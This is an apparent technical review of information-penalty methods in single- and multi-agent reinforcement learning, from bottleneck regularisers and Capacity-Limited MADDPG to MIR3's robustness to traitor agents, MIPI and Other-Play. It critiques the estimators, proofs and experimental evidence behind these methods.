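The middle row makes this experiment convincing. The same network without the penalty does worse than the standard agent, so the gain comes from the penalty. The penalised agent's behaviour also makes sense, as it headed straight from doorway to doorway and glanced into each room. In another task, agents trained on two-room mazes had to solve mazes with ten small rooms. The penalised agent learned to follow walls and solved nearly all of them, while the standard agent solved fewer than half. In a third task, where the maze grew from 6 × 6 to 11 × 11, the penalised agent reached the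 goal 64% of the time, compared with 47% for the best alternative, but these figures are averages over only three runs.

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (Igl, Ciosek and colleagues, 2019) compresses the whole observation. The agent computes a random signal Z from the observation and incurs a penalty when the distribution of Z moves away from a standard Gaussian. The noise that limits the information can also cause the agent to make a mistake that ends an episode before it has learned anything. Selective noise injection therefore switches the noise off while the agent gathers experience and when the critic makes its estimates. The policy update then mixes noisy and noiseless versions of the policy.

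They tested this on a grid world that generates a new layout of one to three rooms for every episode. Their agent solved 43% of the two-room layouts and 21% of the three-room ones, while the alternatives solved under 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room ones. There was no separate test set, but the agent rarely saw the same state twice, so it had to generalise to learn at all. They also used Coinrun, a platform game, training on 500 levels and testing on new ones of the highest difficulty. Their agent again did best, over three runs. Adding dropout or batch normalisation, two common regularisers that also add noise, gave worse results than using weight decay and image distortion alone.

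*Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) again tested changes in physics. Its method starts with little compression and gradually increases the penalty, so that the policy stays good enough to learn from as the noise grows. In CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart, an agent trained this way could handle physical parameters more than ten times larger than those in training. The change was far larger than the 10% in the CLAC experiments, though the task was simpler.

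All three methods limit the signal Z or the goal information, so their success doesn't show that a penalty on I(O;A) alone would succeed too.

### Charging for surprises only

The basic penalty charges 1 bit per step for alternating left and right, however regular the pattern is. Robust Predictable Control, which Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes this charge. The agent learns to predict its next internal signal from the previous signal and action. At each step it incurs a cost of

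log φ(zₜ|oₜ) − log m(zₜ|zₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁),

where φ is the encoder that computes the signal from the observation and m is the prediction. If the prediction is perfect, the cost is zero, so the agent that alternates left and right can do so almost for free. The agent also gets a reason to seek out situations that it can predict. The algorithm adjusts the weight on this cost until the agent meets a chosen average number of bits.

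With a limit of 0.3 bits per observation, a simulated two-legged walker trained this way scored 3,562. A version with a recurrent network, which can remember past observations, scored 1,978. Two methods that compress each observation separately, based on the bottleneck methods of Igl and colleagues and of *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck*, both scored about 530. These scores are from the training task, so they measure how well each method uses a small number of bits.

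When Eysenbach and colleagues randomly withheld observations, the agent filled the gaps with its own predictions and lost less reward than the alternatives. When they made the ant heavier or its body more slippery, the compressed policies held up better than an uncompressed one. Tightening the limit from 3 bits to 0.3 made the policy more robust but lowered its reward under normal conditions. The researchers call the lower training reward the method's main limitation and think it probably can't be removed.

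They also prove that an agent which stops using its observations and acts on predictions alone loses at most R_max √(C/2), where R_max is the highest possible return and C is the information used in an episode. The bound is too loose to explain the results, because at 0.3 bits per step and a discount factor of 0.99 it allows a loss of more than three times R_max.

One of the experiments was a simulated driving task with other cars on the road. The compressed policies overtook fewer cars than the uncompressed ones, and when overtaking was impossible, they left a longer gap behind the car in front. The agent used more bits when it was within 15 metres of another car, and it could avoid this by staying more than 30 metres back. The policy was simpler because it kept away from other cars, which is sensible on a road but would not help a team whose members have to pass objects to each other.

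### Newer results

Results from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed than earlier ones. Gu and colleagues' bottleneck performed best on only half of their tasks outside the training range, and Zisselman and colleagues got their large gains without penalising the agent's own information.

Rosas (2026) studies how coarse a description of a task is good enough for an agent that is still learning. The method merges similar pairs of states and actions, using rate-distortion theory to choose the merges that cause the least distortion. It starts with a very coarse description and moves to a finer one once the error from incomplete learning has fallen to the size of the error from coarseness. A theorem supports this rule by bounding the total error in the estimated values by the sum of these two errors, divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor.

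The table shows how much detail remained when the agent first reached optimal performance on three small benchmarks. Exact merging combines only fully equivalent pairs.

| Task | State-action pairs | Kept by exact merging | Kept by Rosas's method | Information kept, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms (navigation) | 1,664 | 95% | 32% | 9.0 of 10.7 |
| Taxi (collecting passengers) | 3,006 | 33% | 16% | 8.9 of 11.6 |
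| DoorKey (finding a key, then a door) | 1,165 | 20% | 13% | 7.3 of 10.2 |

The savings look large as a share of pairs but more modest in bits, since halving the number of pairs saves only 1 bit. The method also separates the savings from merging states from those from merging actions. In Four Rooms most of the saving comes from merging states, while in Taxi most comes from merging actions, because picking up and dropping off passengers matter only in a few places. In a simulated network of up to seven computers, the share of detail needed for near-optimal control shrank as the network grew.

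Rosas tested each description only on the task it was built for, so these results are not evidence about generalisation. The bits in the table also measure the task description, not the policy's I(O;A).

### From new physics to new partners

To a single agent, partners are part of the environment, so robustness to new physics might carry over to new partners. How far it does depends on the kind of change a new partner brings. Raising gravity by 5% slightly changes the next position at every step, and the best action probably changes little. A teammate who breaks down on 5% of steps may change those steps completely, but leaves the other 95% exactly as they were. An agent can therefore handle small errors at every step and still not know what to do when its teammate stops.

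A new convention is harder still, because it can reverse which action earns the reward, as in the colour-matching game. No setting of friction or mass in these experiments did that. Igl and colleagues concede that compression doesn't guarantee robustness when the data shift, but they justify assuming that it helps because most environments have a consistent underlying mechanism, "like physical laws". But partners from separate training runs may share no such mechanism.

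Gravity stays the same whatever the agent does, but a teammate that is still learning will adapt to an agent that ignores it, perhaps by giving up on coordination.

The physics experiments are still informative about one kind of new partner, because the chain with redrawn hidden values resembles a population of partners who differ in detail but share a tendency, such as drivers who all keep to the right at slightly different speeds. An agent that relies on its habits should do well with a driver it has never met, just as CLAC did with new hidden values after a little practice, but the habit of keeping right would cause a crash in a country where everyone drives on the left.

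## Experiments with an information penalty in multi-agent games

Six weeks after CLAC, Malloy and colleagues applied the information penalty to games where several agents learn at once. Their algorithm, Capacity-Limited MADDPG (November 2020), learned better than ordinary MADDPG in three of the four games they tried. But the quantity it subtracts from the reward isn't policy information, so these results provide little evidence about whether limiting policy information helps.

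### MADDPG with an added penalty

In MADDPG, agent i's actor, μᵢ, maps its observation oᵢ to one definite action, such as a push in some direction. Its critic, Qᵢ, takes as input every agent's observation, collected in x, and all N agents' actions, a₁, …, a_N. All the critics share these inputs, but each agent needs its own critic because the agents' rewards may differ or conflict.

During training, the agents add random noise to their actions in order to explore, and the algorithm stores each step in a replay buffer. It then draws a random minibatch of stored steps and moves each critic's estimate towards the target

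yᵢ = rᵢ + γ Qᵢ′(x′, a₁′, …, a_N′).

Here rᵢ is the reward from the stored step, x′ is what the agents observed next, and aₖ′ is the action agent k's actor would take there. Qᵢ′ is a slowly changing copy of the critic, which keeps the target steady. The actor learns only through the critic. The algorithm computes how Qᵢ would change if the agent's action changed slightly, then adjusts the actor to shift the action in the direction that increases Qᵢ.

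Malloy and colleagues change the target to

yᵢ = rᵢ − β Î + γ Qᵢ′(x′, a₁′, …, a_N′),

where Î is their estimate of the agent's policy information, and leave the actor's update as it was. They hoped that simpler policies would be less likely to overfit to the way other agents behaved earlier in training.

Lowe and colleagues had already proposed a different remedy. They train several sub-policies for each agent and pick one at random at the start of each episode, so that no agent can adapt to a single opponent or partner. With two or three sub-policies per agent, these ensembles beat single policies in competitive games. Malloy and colleagues mention ensembles but don't compare their penalty with them.

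### The argued link to policy consolidation

Malloy and colleagues motivate the penalty by comparing it with policy consolidation, a remedy for catastrophic forgetting (a network's loss of old skills as it learns new ones). Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2019), in *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, connect an agent's policy to a chain of seven hidden policies. A penalty on KL divergence keeps each policy in the chain close to its neighbours, and each policy changes more slowly than the one before it. The chain therefore pulls the agent back towards its behaviour at several points in its past.

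Both methods penalise distance from a baseline, but consolidation compares the policies on each observation separately, while the information penalty compares the policy with p(a), which does not depend on the observation. Suppose a goalkeeper has learned to dive left when the striker leans left and right when the striker leans right. Consolidation would penalise a switch to "always dive left" but not keeping the learned response. The information penalty would be up to 1 bit per shot for the learned response and zero for "always dive left", so it can erase a skill that consolidation would protect. Malloy and colleagues acknowledge that the baselines differ but consider the methods similar enough to justify the experiment.

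They also state that nobody had applied either method to multi-agent games, which is wrong for consolidation. Kaplanis and colleagues trained simulated four-legged sumo wrestlers against the latest copies of themselves, in three runs. The finished wrestlers beat nearly all of their own earlier versions and lost narrowly to a few very late ones. Several agents trained with PPO, the standard algorithm that consolidation builds on, lost to many of their earlier versions. By the end of training, the consolidated wrestlers were also better on average than every PPO agent, though only marginally better than one.

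Playing an agent against its past selves tests directly for forgetting. Malloy and colleagues didn't run this test or train a consolidated agent for comparison, so the link between the two methods still rests on analogy.

### What the estimator measures

Mutual information is H(A) − H(A|O), and Malloy and colleagues estimate the two entropies separately:

1. For H(A), they take the mean and variance of the agent's last 100 actions and feed them into a running average with a learning rate of 0.001. This gives a Gaussian that describes recent behaviour.
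2. For H(A|O), they fit a second Gaussian to the actions in the current replay minibatch.
3. They subtract the second entropy from the first.

The mistake is in step 2. H(A|O) is conditional on the observation, so any estimate has to use the observations. The minibatch mixes actions from many observations, and the fit ignores which action went with which observation. The second Gaussian therefore gives another estimate of H(A), from older data. Shuffling the stored actions among the observations would destroy any relation between them but leave Î unchanged.

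Doubling the standard deviation of a Gaussian raises its entropy by 1 bit. With correctly calculated entropies, Î in bits is therefore

log₂(spread of recent actions / spread of minibatch actions),

where "spread" means standard deviation. The table applies this to an agent with a single continuous action, such as a steering angle. An agent that "follows" its observation sets the angle in proportion to a Gaussian sensor reading, with noise that makes up a tenth of the total spread.

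| What the agent now does | Spread of recent actions | Spread of minibatch actions | True policy information, in bits | Î, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its observation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows its observation | 1 | 1 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Ignores its observation, but varies its actions more than before | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows its observation, but varies its actions less than before | 0.5 | 1 | 3.3 | −1 |

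So Î measures whether the agent's actions have recently become more or less varied. About half the weight in the running average comes from the last 700 steps, whereas the minibatch comes from the whole replay buffer. An agent that settles down after a period of wide exploration will tend to have a negative Î, which turns the penalty into a bonus, however closely the agent follows its observations. (Malloy and colleagues write of penalising the estimate's "magnitude", but their formula contains no absolute value.)

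Their formula for the entropies also weights common actions twice. To estimate entropy from sampled actions, you average −log p(a) over the samples. The formula instead sums −p(a) log p(a), even though common actions already appear more often in the sample. For actions drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, this gives about 0.33 nats per sampled action. With a standard deviation of 2 it gives 0.26, although the true entropy is 0.69 nats higher. Because the formula sums instead of averaging, the total also grows with the size of the minibatch, so a larger minibatch would strengthen the penalty at the same β. The code behind the experiments may well differ from the printed formula.

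Malloy and colleagues needed a new estimator because MADDPG's actions are deterministic, whereas CLAC's policy outputs a mean and a variance for each observation. They also mistakenly believed that a deterministic policy always has zero mutual information, and cited MADDPG's ensembles as a source of randomness that makes the quantity meaningful. But ensembles are optional in MADDPG, and the capacity-limited algorithm as printed doesn't include them.

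### One penalty per minibatch, or one per action

In the algorithm as printed, a single Î applies to the whole minibatch. If Î stays constant, subtracting βÎ at every step lowers every value that the critic learns by βÎ/(1 − γ). With β = 0.01, Î = 1 and the γ of 0.95 that Lowe and colleagues use, two actions with values of 5 and 4 would instead have values of 4.8 and 3.8. The actor learns from how the value changes with the action, which this shift doesn't affect. The actor also gets no gradient from Î directly, because Î depends on stored actions, which the actor's current parameters can't alter.

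In practice, Î varies from one minibatch to the next, which adds a little noise to the critic's targets. This noise might help or harm learning, but for reasons unrelated to information. The printed target has no term for the end of an episode, so a fixed penalty per step does not encourage agents to finish early, as it otherwise could in games that allow this.

The accompanying text suggests another possibility. It describes calculating the probability of each action in the minibatch, so the code may have given every action its own penalty:

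log(density under the minibatch Gaussian) − log(density under the recent Gaussian).

This penalty would affect the actor, because the critic would learn that some actions are penalised more than others. Suppose both Gaussians are centred on zero, and the recent one has a standard deviation of 0.5 while the minibatch one has a standard deviation of 1. An action of 0 then earns a bonus of 0.69β and an action of 1 incurs a penalty of 0.81β, so the agent learns to avoid unusual actions. The effect reverses when recent actions are more varied than those in the minibatch. If the recent standard deviation is 2, an action of 0 incurs a penalty of 0.69β and an action of 2 earns a bonus of 0.81β.

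Removing the minibatch term would correct this version. If a deterministic actor's exploration noise is the same size on every observation, H(A|O) is constant. Subtracting β × I(O;A) from the expected reward is then equivalent, up to a constant, to adding β log p(a) to each reward, so a true information penalty discourages actions that the agent rarely takes. This penalty needs only a model of p(a), and the recent Gaussian could serve as a rough one. Subtracting the minibatch term cancels some of the penalty, or all of it when the two Gaussians coincide.

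### Results in four games

All four games come from the set that Lowe and colleagues used, in which agents move around a flat world with landmarks. Malloy and colleagues tried β = 0.01 and β = 0.001, trained with five random seeds per setting, and plotted the average reward during training with 99% confidence intervals.

| Game | What the agents do | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative communication | A speaker knows which of three landmarks is the target and signals to a listener, who has to go there | Both penalties ended above MADDPG; β = 0.001 did best and varied least between seeds |
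| Cooperative navigation | Three agents spread out to cover three landmarks | β = 0.001 learned quickly and varied little between seeds |
| Keep-away | One agent heads for a target, and an adversary that doesn't know the target tries to push it away | Penalised agents did well against MADDPG adversaries; penalised adversaries reduced the reward of MADDPG agents, especially at β = 0.01 |
| Physical deception | Two agents try to reach a target without giving it away to an adversary | No clear gain |

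Malloy and colleagues report the results for physical deception inconsistently. They list β = 0.001 among the settings that made little difference, but also give it as the value large enough to do harm. One of these is presumably a misprint. They don't know why the penalty failed to help in this game. They suggest that the cause may be specific to this game or may apply to games that mix cooperation with competition, of which they tested only this one.

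The improvement in cooperative communication is hard to explain as an effect of limiting information. The speaker has to send log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, to name one of three equally likely landmarks. A true information penalty would penalise this message but not a speaker that always sends the same signal. Lowe and colleagues found that simpler algorithms fail in this game because the speaker repeats one signal, and the listener learns to ignore it and moves to the middle of the landmarks. A correct penalty at these small values of β might not cause that failure, but it would push the agents towards it. If the penalty helped, it probably did so by stabilising learning or by changing how the agents explored.

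Chance could also explain the result. With five seeds, a 99% confidence interval based on the t-distribution extends about two standard deviations on either side of the mean. Suppose the agents have a 70% chance of learning to communicate in each run, with or without the penalty. All five seeds for a given β would then succeed 17% of the time, and all five would succeed for at least one of two β values 31% of the time. That β would appear to give better and more consistent results than a setting where one or two seeds failed.

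The published comparison for keep-away has four curves, one for each value of β in each role, but none shows two ordinary MADDPG agents playing each other. The curves suggest that a penalised player has some advantage, but without that baseline they can't show how much of it comes from a better attacker and how much from a better defender.

Malloy and colleagues conclude that their method is a good candidate for improving generalisation. But they report only training curves, which show how each agent performs with the partners and opponents it is learning alongside. They didn't test any agent with a new partner. They also didn't report how many bits the finished policies used, so even if Î were sound, we couldn't tell whether the better agents were the simpler ones. Lowe and colleagues did evaluate their agents after training, over 1,000 further iterations, and gave figures that others can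 check, such as the 84% of the time that their listener reached the target in cooperative communication.

Malloy, Sims and colleagues (2021) followed this work with *Capacity-Limited Decentralized Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Games*, an eight-page paper for the IEEE Conference on Games. There appears to be no published replication of Capacity-Limited MADDPG by another group, perhaps partly because researchers have moved to newer algorithms. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), few researchers still use MADDPG itself, although many newer algorithms have adopted its centralised critic.

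### Staying close to past behaviour in StarCraft

A related penalty has better experimental support. Su and Lu (2021), in *Divergence-Regularized Multi-Agent Actor-Critic*, subtract

ω log[π(a|o)/ρ(a|o)]

from each reward, where ρ is a slow-moving average of the agent's own policy and ω sets the strength of the penalty. Their method, DMAC, applies the penalty in the actor's update as well as in the critic's target, so it acts on the policy directly.

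If ρ is exactly the previous policy, the team's reward can't fall from one update to the next. Repeating the previous policy incurs no penalty, so the policy with the highest penalised reward must earn at least as much as the previous one, even after its penalty is subtracted. Its reward before the subtraction must therefore be at least as high too. This assumes that each update finds the best policy, whereas the practical algorithm takes one gradient step at a time.

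Su and Lu also prove that the policy this process settles on picks only actions that are best according to its own action values. That is the standard condition for an optimal policy, so with exact updates the penalty leaves no lasting bias. (Their stated result is weaker, a bound on the lost reward that grows with ω.) The penalty disappears because ρ converges to DMAC's policy as that policy settles. An information penalty does leave a lasting bias, because p(a) can never match a policy that responds to its observations. Su and Lu make a similar point about the method of Grau-Moya and colleagues, which still changes the original objective because its baseline depends only on the action.

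They added DMAC to four existing algorithms and tested them first on a randomly generated game with three agents, 30 states and five actions per agent. All four algorithms finished with a higher reward than without it. When they varied the strength of the penalty, ω, for one of the algorithms, COMA, values from 0.1 to 1 worked well. At 10 and above the penalty swamped the reward, and at 0.01 and below the agents explored too little.

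The main tests used five maps from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each agent controls one unit in a battle. Su and Lu trained with five seeds and report 95% confidence intervals. DMAC improved the final result, the speed of learning or both in most cases. Some of these comparisons mix the penalty with other changes. For example, COMA normally learns only from fresh experience, but the DMAC version also learns from stored experience, which Su and Lu credit for part of the improvement. The comparison with MAAC isolates the penalty better because they left that algorithm's network design unchanged, and DMAC did significantly better on all five maps. To compare DMAC with an entropy bonus, they used FOP, a strong algorithm that already includes one. The DMAC version of FOP learned much faster on one map and performed better on the other four.

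These gains are evidence that keeping agents close to their own past behaviour can help a team learn, but not that limiting information does, since a policy that matches its own past incurs no penalty however many bits it uses. Su and Lu also measured agents' performance only with the teammates they had trained with.

### A valid estimator and a decisive test

For discrete actions, such as the speaker's signals in cooperative communication, you can calculate policy information directly from its definition, using a batch of observations collected with the current policy.

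For continuous actions with exploration noise, the policy on each observation is a known distribution centred on the actor's output. From S observations o₁, …, o_S, with one sampled action for each, the estimate is the average over j of

log π(aⱼ|oⱼ) − log[(1/S) Σₖ π(aⱼ|oₖ)].

The first term uses the observation that produced the action. The second measures how likely the same action would be on a typical observation, without assuming that p(a) is Gaussian. This estimate tends to be too low and cannot exceed log₂ S bits, which is 10 bits for 1,024 observations. Leaving the action's own observation (k = j) out of the sum gives an estimate that tends to be too high, so calculating both gives a range for the true value. Shuffling the actions among the observations is a simple check, because a sound estimate should then not be positive.

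With such an estimator, an experiment could separate the effect of the penalty from its possible side effects. It would train agents with several values of β, including zero, and give each setting the same amount of tuning. It would also need to compare the penalty with other methods, at least an entropy bonus and MADDPG's own ensembles. A useful placebo would subtract a random number, similar in size to the penalty, from every target in a minibatch, much as the printed version of Capacity-Limited MADDPG may do. If the placebo helped as much as the penalty, the improvement could not be attributed to limiting information.

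The researchers would then compare the agents' rewards in cross-play with those they earn alongside their training partners. Ten runs of a two-player game with distinct roles give 90 cross-play pairings, but the confidence intervals have to reflect that there are only ten independent runs.

The choice of game matters as well. In cooperative communication, suppose the speaker has three signals and each run settles at random on one of the six possible codes for the three landmarks. A speaker and listener from different runs will agree on one landmark in three on average, even if both communicate perfectly with their own partners. All six codes use 1.58 bits, so the penalty is the same for each. Cooperative navigation is a fairer test, because all the agents can see the landmarks and each other, so agents that haven't trained together have a shared basis for dividing up the work. The penalty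 would pass if tighter limits reduced both the measured bits and the loss with unfamiliar partners, without lowering the reward with either kind of partner.

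## Experiments with failing and unfamiliar teammates

Malloy and colleagues tested their agents only with the partners they had trained with. Two later methods, MIR3 and MIPI, penalise information and were tested on teams whose membership had changed. In the MIR3 tests a teammate became a saboteur, and in the MIPI tests the team grew larger. Neither method was tested by pairing agents from separate training runs, which other researchers have done many times with different regularisers.

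### Preparing for sabotage without a saboteur

A robot in a team may break down or fall under an attacker's control. The usual defence is max-min training, in which the team trains against an adversary that picks the worst possible actions. But any combination of agents may fail, and a team of ten has 1,023 combinations. Some methods treat every other agent as an adversary, which can make agents too pessimistic to cooperate. Others train on the different combinations but may spend too little time on each.

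MIR3, which Simin Li and colleagues propose in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, trains agents in play where none of them fails. At each step it subtracts β × I(h;a) from the team's reward, where h is all the agents' histories and a is all their actions (the paper writes β as λ). This is meant to help because a failing agent's mistakes change what its teammates observe, so teammates that react less to their histories should be less easily misled.

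Histories are too varied for a direct calculation of I(h;a). Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, offer an estimator that needs only samples. A network q learns to predict an agent's action from its history, and the estimate is

average of log q(a|h) − average of log q(a′|h),

where a is the action the agent really took and a′ is an action from some other moment. The more the agent's actions depend on its history, the better the network predicts a than a′. Unlike the estimator in Capacity-Limited MADDPG, this one keeps track of which action went with which history.

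If the network's predictions are exact, the CLUB estimate is never too low, but it can be far too high. The even-split policy from the opening example uses 0.53 bits when it errs 10% of the time, but CLUB gives 1.27. When it errs only 1% of the time, it uses 0.92 bits and CLUB gives 3.25, although a choice between two actions can't carry more than 1 bit. The estimate grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, so a CLUB penalty penalises agents especially heavily when they are nearly certain what to do. If the network predicts poorly, the estimate can be too low, and it is zero if the network ignores the history.

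In the published algorithm, MIR3 runs CLUB separately for each agent and adds up the results. This sum penalises coordinated actions, such as several units shooting at the same enemy, more heavily than a joint penalty would.

The journal version of October 2025 describes an alternative that takes less computation, a single estimate of the information between the game's state and the team's actions. Li and colleagues call this an upper bound as well, because the state contains more than the histories do. The data-processing inequality gives the opposite result, since the actions depend on the state only through the histories, and so the state can't contain more information about the actions than the histories do. For example, an agent that alternates left and right from memory uses 1 bit of its history, but the state gives no information about the agent's next move unless the state records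 the last one. The text and the pseudocode specify different estimates for MIR3, so it isn't clear which one the experiments penalised.

### The robustness bound

Li and colleagues argue that MIR3 maximises a lower bound on what the team's designer really wants. That is the return in normal play plus the return under a worst-case attack, averaged over the combinations of compromised agents. They work in a framework called control as inference, where the probability of an action grows exponentially with the reward it leads to and the objective includes an entropy bonus. Write π for the team's policy. The normal-play part of the objective is then the reward plus H(a|h), and the attack part is the reward minus log π(a|h). Their proof proceeds as follows:

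1. The attacker wants the opposite of what the defenders want, so log π_attack(a|h) = −log π(a|h) + c for some constant c. Li and colleagues use this to rewrite the compromised agents' terms, and drop c.
2. They change −log π(a|h) to +log π(a|h) for the agents that still work. The log of a probability is never positive, so this can only lower the total.
3. They drop the reward earned under attack. This also lowers the total, provided that rewards are never negative.
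4. They assume that histories, averaged over all the failure cases, are uniformly distributed. From this they conclude that the remaining attack term is at least −H(a), where H(a) is the entropy of the team's actions.
5. They add the H(a|h) from normal play, and H(a|h) − H(a) = −I(h;a). What remains is the reward in normal play minus the information.

Step 1 holds only if the defenders' policy is already the best response to the attack in question. The team uses a single policy for every failure case, so that policy can't be the best response to all of them. Step 3 removes the return under attack, the quantity the bound was supposed to protect.

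Li and colleagues acknowledge that the uniform assumption in step 4 may fail and that the bound can be loose. The step doesn't need the assumption, because knowing the history never increases the average uncertainty about the action. Step 5 has a more serious problem, because its H(a) describes play under attack while its H(a|h) describes normal play, so their difference is not the mutual information of either. For example, if only o₁ and o₂ occur in normal play, the even-split agent always goes left and MIR3's penalty is zero. If an attack makes all four observations equally common, H(a) is 1 bit, which the proof would subtract.

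Because MIR3 trains without failures, it can also give the same training score to a policy that handles failures and one that doesn't. For example, two teams might each have two robots, with each robot guarding a door. In one team, a robot would cover both doors if its partner broke down, and in the other it would stay where it was. No robot breaks down during training, so both teams earn the same reward and use no information. The bound is best read as a motivation for the method, and the evidence for MIR3 comes from its experiments.

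### Results under attack

The main tests used six StarCraft battles and two base algorithms, MADDPG and QMIX. QMIX combines the agents' separate action values into a value for the whole team. A single compromised unit made the standard battles unwinnable, so Li and colleagues gave the team extra units, for example by pitting four marines against three.

The researchers trained each method with five random seeds. They then froze the team's policies and trained an adversary to control one agent and make the team lose. They did this for each agent in turn, which gives 20 results per method for a team of four. Those 20 results come from only five training runs, so if the published 95% confidence intervals treat them as independent, the intervals are too narrow.

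The main baselines for MIR3 were M3DDPG, ROMAX, ERNIE and ROM-Q. M3DDPG and ROMAX treat all the other agents as adversaries, and they ran only with MADDPG because they need a centralised critic. ERNIE keeps small worst-case changes from having large effects, and ROM-Q trains against different sets of compromised agents. MIR3 did best under attack in all six battles with both base algorithms, and it performed no worse without an attack. The extra units probably made normal play easier, which would make a small loss hard to see. MIR3 also did best with two traitors in the team. The baselines performed well against the adversaries they faced in training but lost to stronger ones trained afterwards.

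The agents' behaviour fits Li and colleagues' explanation. With four marines against three, plain MADDPG agents followed the traitor's lead, walked forward without shooting and died. Agents trained with the other robust methods mostly ignored the traitor but no longer concentrated their fire on one enemy. MIR3 agents ignored the traitor and still concentrated their fire. With nine marines against eight, even MIR3 agents sometimes failed to attack the same target.

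The results depend heavily on β, the size of the penalty. Li and colleagues varied it from zero upwards in the battle of four marines against three. Values up to 0.0005 made the team more robust and slightly improved normal play. Above 0.0005, performance collapsed both with and without an attack, which they attribute to agents no longer using their histories at all. They chose 0.0005, the highest value before the collapse, for the StarCraft tests with MADDPG. Tuning β partly on results under attack weakens the claim that MIR3 needs no experience of failures.

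MIR3 added little training time in the original tests. It added 11% to MADDPG's training time in StarCraft, 17% to QMIX's and 3% in a task where ten robots gather in one place. In the gathering task, an epoch took 0.63 seconds with MIR3, 1.57 with ERNIE and 2.82 with ROMAX. The journal version adds a battle of nine marines against eight, in which MIR3 increased training time by 55%.

Li and colleagues then transferred the gathering policies from simulation to ten small wheeled robots in an arena two metres square, with one robot as the traitor. They ran each method ten times from the same starting positions. MIR3's average reward was 14.29% higher than that of the best rival. Plain MADDPG failed completely, and the traitor still misled at least one robot under the other rival methods. In simulation, plain MADDPG agents had learned to form a tight group and wait for the others, so they kept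 waiting for the traitor, which never came. MIR3 agents chased the traitor instead, although nobody had trained them to. The real robots running MIR3 did not chase the traitor, but they gathered without being drawn away.

The journal version reports similar gains for simulated quadcopters trained with MAPPO, an algorithm that uses stochastic policies. In that comparison, EIR, which works out which teammates are unreliable and responds accordingly, did well but not as well as MIR3. In two StarCraft battles, MIR3 also coped better than MADDPG and the max-min methods with three problems that don't involve a traitor: noisy observations, agents that repeated their last action 30% of the time, and stronger opponents. Replacing CLUB with other estimators gave somewhat weaker but still competitive results. The same group ran all these experiments.

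The experiments did not compare MIR3 with an entropy bonus. CLUB, like an entropy bonus, penalises near-certainty, so some of MIR3's advantage may come from randomness in training rather than from the policy using less information. Li and colleagues expect max-min training to remain competitive when only a few kinds of failure are possible.

Konan, Seraj and Gombolay (2022) recommend the opposite approach in *Iterated Reasoning with Mutual Information in Cooperative and Byzantine Decentralized Teaming*. They make each agent's policy depend on its neighbours' policies, which raises a lower bound on the information that teammates' actions share, and report faster learning and higher rewards in several cooperative tasks. Li and colleagues object that closer coordination can spread one agent's failure through the team. Both may be right, because depending on teammates can help while they all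 work but cause harm when one stops working.

### Larger teams than in training

A penalty on all policy information also discourages an agent from using what it knows about itself, such as its own health. Wang, Ye and Lu, in *Mutual-Information Regularized Multi-Agent Policy Iteration*, penalise only the use of information about the rest of the team. Their method, MIPI, subtracts

β log[π(a|own information, team information)/π(a|own information)]

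for each agent. The default policy in the denominator sees the agent's own information, so using that is free, much as InfoBot charges only for information about the goal. To learn this default, MIPI splits the team at random into imaginary smaller groups and averages the agent's behaviour over them. Wang and colleagues prove that their procedure converges when the default is fixed, but concede that the proof doesn't cover this approximation.

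Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a game for two players, each of type A or B. In training there is always one of each. The pair earns 10 if A picks 0 and B picks 1, 8 if both pick 0, and nothing otherwise. In the test both players are B, and they earn 10 if both pick 1, 8 if both pick 0, and nothing otherwise. Always picking 0 earns 8 with both line-ups, and Wang and colleagues report that the penalty helped agents find behaviour that carries over. However, the pair would earn 10 with both line-ups if A always picked 0 and B always picked 1, and neither player would need to know anything about its partner.

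The StarCraft experiment is more informative. Wang and colleagues trained teams of three to five units, then tested teams of six, seven and eight against equally large enemy forces. They also ran their method without the penalty, and with an entropy bonus in its place. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, averaged over five seeds. SZ, CSZ and MMM are mixes of unit types.

| Units and team size | Information penalty | No penalty | Entropy bonus |
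|---|---|---|---|
| SZ, 3–5 (training) | 0.659 | 0.621 | 0.105 |
| SZ, 8 | 0.276 | 0.154 | 0.010 |
| CSZ, 3–5 (training) | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.316 |
| CSZ, 8 | 0.261 | 0.172 | 0.066 |
| MMM, 3–5 (training) | 0.548 | 0.545 | 0.265 |
| MMM, 8 | 0.467 | 0.319 | 0.075 |

Removing the penalty barely changed performance on the training teams but lowered it a lot on teams of eight. In SZ and MMM, this gap is large compared with the variation between seeds, but in CSZ it could be chance. With six units in MMM, the version without the penalty did slightly better. The entropy bonus did badly even in training, so its weight was probably wrong, and the comparison is weak evidence about entropy bonuses in general.

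This is the clearest evidence that an information penalty helps when a team changes, because everything except the penalty stayed the same. However, all the units in a test had learned together, so they met more teammates than before but none with different conventions.

### Partners from another training run

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of working with a new partner without time to adapt. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a problem for designers who build their agents separately. They may agree on a learning method in advance, but not on what the agents should learn. The standard test, cross-play, pairs agents from separate training runs.

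In one example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, but those levers are interchangeable, so agents from different runs match only one time in nine and average 0.11. The 0.9 lever is a better choice because it is the only one that strangers can distinguish from the others.

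Other-Play makes agents find such choices. A symmetry of a game is a relabelling of its states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both pay 1. In each training episode, Other-Play relabels the game at random and separately for each agent, so that the agents maximise

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where J is the return and φ is a random symmetry applied to the partner's policy. An agent that always picks lever 3 now averages 0.11 in training as well, because its partner's "lever 3" may be any of the nine. No symmetry moves the 0.9 lever, so picking it earns 0.9. Hu and colleagues prove that if your partner's designer uses Other-Play, you can't do better than to use it too.

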